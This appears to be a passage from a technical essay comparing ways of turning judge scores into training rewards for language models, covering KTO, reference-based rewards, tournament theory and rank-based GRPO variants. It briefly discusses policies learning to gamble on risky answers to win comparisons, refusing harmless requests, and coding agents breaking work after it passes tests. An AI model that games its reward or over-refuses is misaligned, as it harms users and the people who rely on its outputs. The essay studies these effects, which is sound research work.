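Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on single outputs labeled good or bad instead of pairs. It computes log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how much more likely an output has become since training began, and compares this log ratio with an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. Training raises the log ratio for good outputs and lowers it for bad ones, but pushes less when the ratio is already far above or below the drift estimate.

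Both acceptable rice answers would be labeled "good", and so would both refusals to break into a neighbor's email. Training would therefore not directly push down the second-best response in either pair. Two failures would both be labeled "bad", whereas DPO would have to favor one of them.

This method helps only if the labels come from judging each output against the standard. A developer who already has preference pairs can convert them by labeling every winner good and every loser bad, but training then still penalizes acceptable losers. Even labels based on the standard don't distinguish between acceptable outputs, so this method, like a pass/fail reward, gives the policy no incentive to turn a plain answer into a full one.

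### Comparing with a fixed reference

Some judges are better at comparing two outputs than at scoring one. With such a judge, a developer can compare each output to a fixed one that just meets the standard, instead of to the policy's other samples. The result depends only on the prompt and the output being judged, so it is an absolute reward by the test for classifying training signals, and improvements in the group's other samples can't change it.

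How the developer scores a tie is critical. Suppose the reference for the rice question is the plain answer. If a win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, the three answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and the plain answer's push is −0.08, no better than under an ordinary win rate. If a tie also earns 1, the push is +0.04, as with the cap. Any answer at least as good as the reference should therefore earn the full reward.

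Fu and colleagues tested a smoother version, Preference as Reward, which sets the reward to σ(r − r₀), where r is the output's reward-model score and r₀ is the score of an answer from the starting model. The reward keeps rising as r increases, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and never exceeds 1. Raising r from r₀ to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from four points above r₀ to five adds only 0.01.

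This method reached a 70.8% win rate in the experiment where training on the raw reward ended at 0.1%, and it beat every other approach tested. It needed only one reference answer per prompt. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from a second dataset and preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think the method helps mainly by making the critic's task easier, and GRPO has no critic. Dividing by the standard deviation could also have reduced the benefit, since it would undo the leveling off of rewards when every output in a group scores well above the reference. The reference answers also came from the starting model, so they reflected its initial performance rather than a standard of acceptability. For a harmful request, a suitable reference would be a short, sound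 refusal.

### Tournaments with a minimum standard

Contest organizers face a similar choice. Many tournaments, such as a robot race with a required distance, award prizes only to contestants who reach a set level. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) adds such a minimum to Lazear and Rosen's model, in which performance is effort plus luck. Contestants who fall short get nothing, and the rest receive prizes by rank.

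They find that the standard that produces the most effort is always at a mode of performance, meaning a level where results cluster, because that is where a little more effort is most likely to help a contestant meet it. If luck follows a normal distribution, this standard disqualifies each contestant half the time. It is chosen to increase effort, so a developer shouldn't use it to decide what counts as acceptable.

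The prizes that produce the most effort depend on how common extreme luck is. Paying only the best qualifier works best when luck is normally distributed, and for many other thin-tailed distributions. With heavy-tailed luck, where a few results are far above the rest, it's best to pay everyone who qualifies the same amount. The standard is then low enough that everyone who makes the expected effort passes, so nobody is really competing. Drugov and colleagues point out that individual bonuses would have the same effect.

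Winner-take-all prizes do better in the first case largely because the prize budget is limited. In the model, with eight contestants and normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1, one more unit of effort raises a contestant's expected prize by about 0.18 times the budget if only the best qualifier gets a prize, and by 0.05 times the budget if each qualifier gets an eighth of it. But training rewards don't have to come out of a fixed budget. A developer can use a pass/fail reward, which gives every passing output the full prize and raises the figure to 0.40.

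In the model, luck is also fixed, but a policy can learn to gamble. In the earlier group with seven steady answers, a winner-take-all prize favored a bold eighth answer (a 30% chance of winning) or a brittle one (90%) over another steady one (12.5%). Adding a minimum of 5 doesn't change these chances, because bold and brittle answers that fail would have lost anyway.

A large enough penalty for missing the standard would work. With a prize of 1, the penalty must exceed 0.25 to make the bold answer a poor choice and 7.75 to do the same for the brittle one. Unlike the penalties for coming last, this one applies to every failure in the group and to no acceptable output. Rewarding all qualifiers equally needs no such penalty, since a pass/fail reward already favors the steady answer.

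### The case for relative rewards

These repairs all depend on being able to tell whether an output meets the standard. Niu and colleagues argue that absolute rewards often give group-based training too little signal. In their GRPO runs with right-or-wrong rewards, fewer than 40% of prompts late in training produced both right and wrong answers, so most of the computation contributed nothing to the policy's training. Reward-model scores have no upper limit, and one extreme score can shift the group mean enough to distort the advantage of every other output in the group.

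The method ranks the outputs in each group. On problems with a known answer, right answers always rank above wrong ones, and shorter right answers rank above longer ones. A high rank adds a bonus of at most 0.1 to the right-or-wrong reward. On writing tasks, the rank alone determines the reward.

The method did better than GRPO in most comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 65.9% on eight math tests and used 5,025 tokens per answer, compared with 62.9% and 6,567 tokens with GRPO. On a writing benchmark, converting reward scores to ranks raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one existing reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another.

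In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reward each output with the share of its group that it equals or beats. When they varied the size of the reward model from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, their results stayed consistent while GRPO's changed considerably. This makes sense for reward models trained on pairs, which rank outputs more reliably than they score them.

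These are good reasons to use ranks when scores are unreliable, but further tests by Niu and colleagues weaken the case for ranking acceptable outputs against each other. In one test, they ranked the correct answers at random. Average accuracy on four math tests was 36.3% for GRPO, 37.5% with random ranks and 38.0% with real ranks, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on knowing which correct answer was better. In a separate comparison, the method scored a point higher than GRPO with groups of eight, but both averaged 55.4% with groups of 16.

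Progress measured by comparisons can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, each update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. Suppose the first policy always scores 6, the second scores 7 in 60% of its answers and 1 in the rest, and the third scores 10 in 40% of its answers and 2 in the rest. The second beats the first 60% of the time and the third beats the second 64% of the time, yet the third beats the first only 40% of the time. If an acceptable answer must score at least 5, the third policy also fails in 60% of its answers, while the first never does.

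Zhu and colleagues show that reweighting the comparisons to represent a fixed reference model avoids this circularity, because the policy's win rate against that model then never falls. But a policy can beat a fixed model more often while its worst answers get worse, so a developer still needs to track the share of answers below the standard.

A tie among eight right answers is a missed chance to improve the policy if the developer wants it to be as good at math as possible. But if the goal is to meet a standard, the policy has nothing left to learn from that prompt, and the developer can use the computation on harder ones. Ranking is most useful among outputs below the standard, where it can show which failure came closest without making any acceptable output less likely.

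### A matched experiment

A direct test would be to train four copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same judge scoring every output out of ten and 5 as the standard of acceptability. Only the conversion from scores to rewards would differ.

| Copy | Reward in a group of eight | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Capped | The mark, or 5 if the mark is higher | Fewest answers below the standard, but little improvement above it |
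| Absolute | The mark | Highest average mark |
| Win rate | Share of the other seven that it beats, with ties counting half | Good runners-up disappear, and brittle answers become more common |
| Winner-take-all | 1 for the highest mark and 0 for the rest, with ties split | Most answers below the standard where quality is uncertain |

For all four copies, the developer should subtract the group mean from each reward but not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would blur the differences between the copies. Marks vary much more than win rates, so the same drift penalty would restrain some copies more than others. The developer should therefore compare the copies at points where they have moved equally far from the starting model, as Chen and colleagues did in their tests of tied pairs. Each copy needs several training runs.

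The prompts should include some tasks on which the policy can't predict its mark, since it can only take risks when the mark is uncertain. They should also include questions the policy can't answer, harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and coding tasks with hidden tests. On forecasting questions, the mark should come from a proper scoring rule, and the capped copy should receive that mark without a cap.

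After training, the developer samples many answers to new prompts, and a grader that played no part in training marks them. Six measurements would cover the predicted habits:

- the share of answers below the standard
- the spread of marks on each prompt, including how bad the worst answers are
- the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy
- the rate of harmful replies to harmful requests
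- the rate of refusals of harmless requests
- the steps a coding agent takes after its work first passes the hidden tests, and how often those steps break it

If the win-rate and winner-take-all copies do worse than the absolute copy on these measures, comparison is the likely cause. If the absolute copy does just as badly and only the capped copy does better, the pressure comes from rewarding quality without limit, and removing the comparison wouldn't help.

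Three published studies each cover part of this design, but none trained all four copies. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with absolute and relative rewards. Average math scores were 31.3% for GRPO and 32.1% for their method, with answers of similar length, but their method also limited penalties and favored short answers, so the ranking wasn't the only difference. Fu and colleagues compared raw and bounded rewards from the same starting model, and *CoRPO* compared baselines with the reward held fixed.
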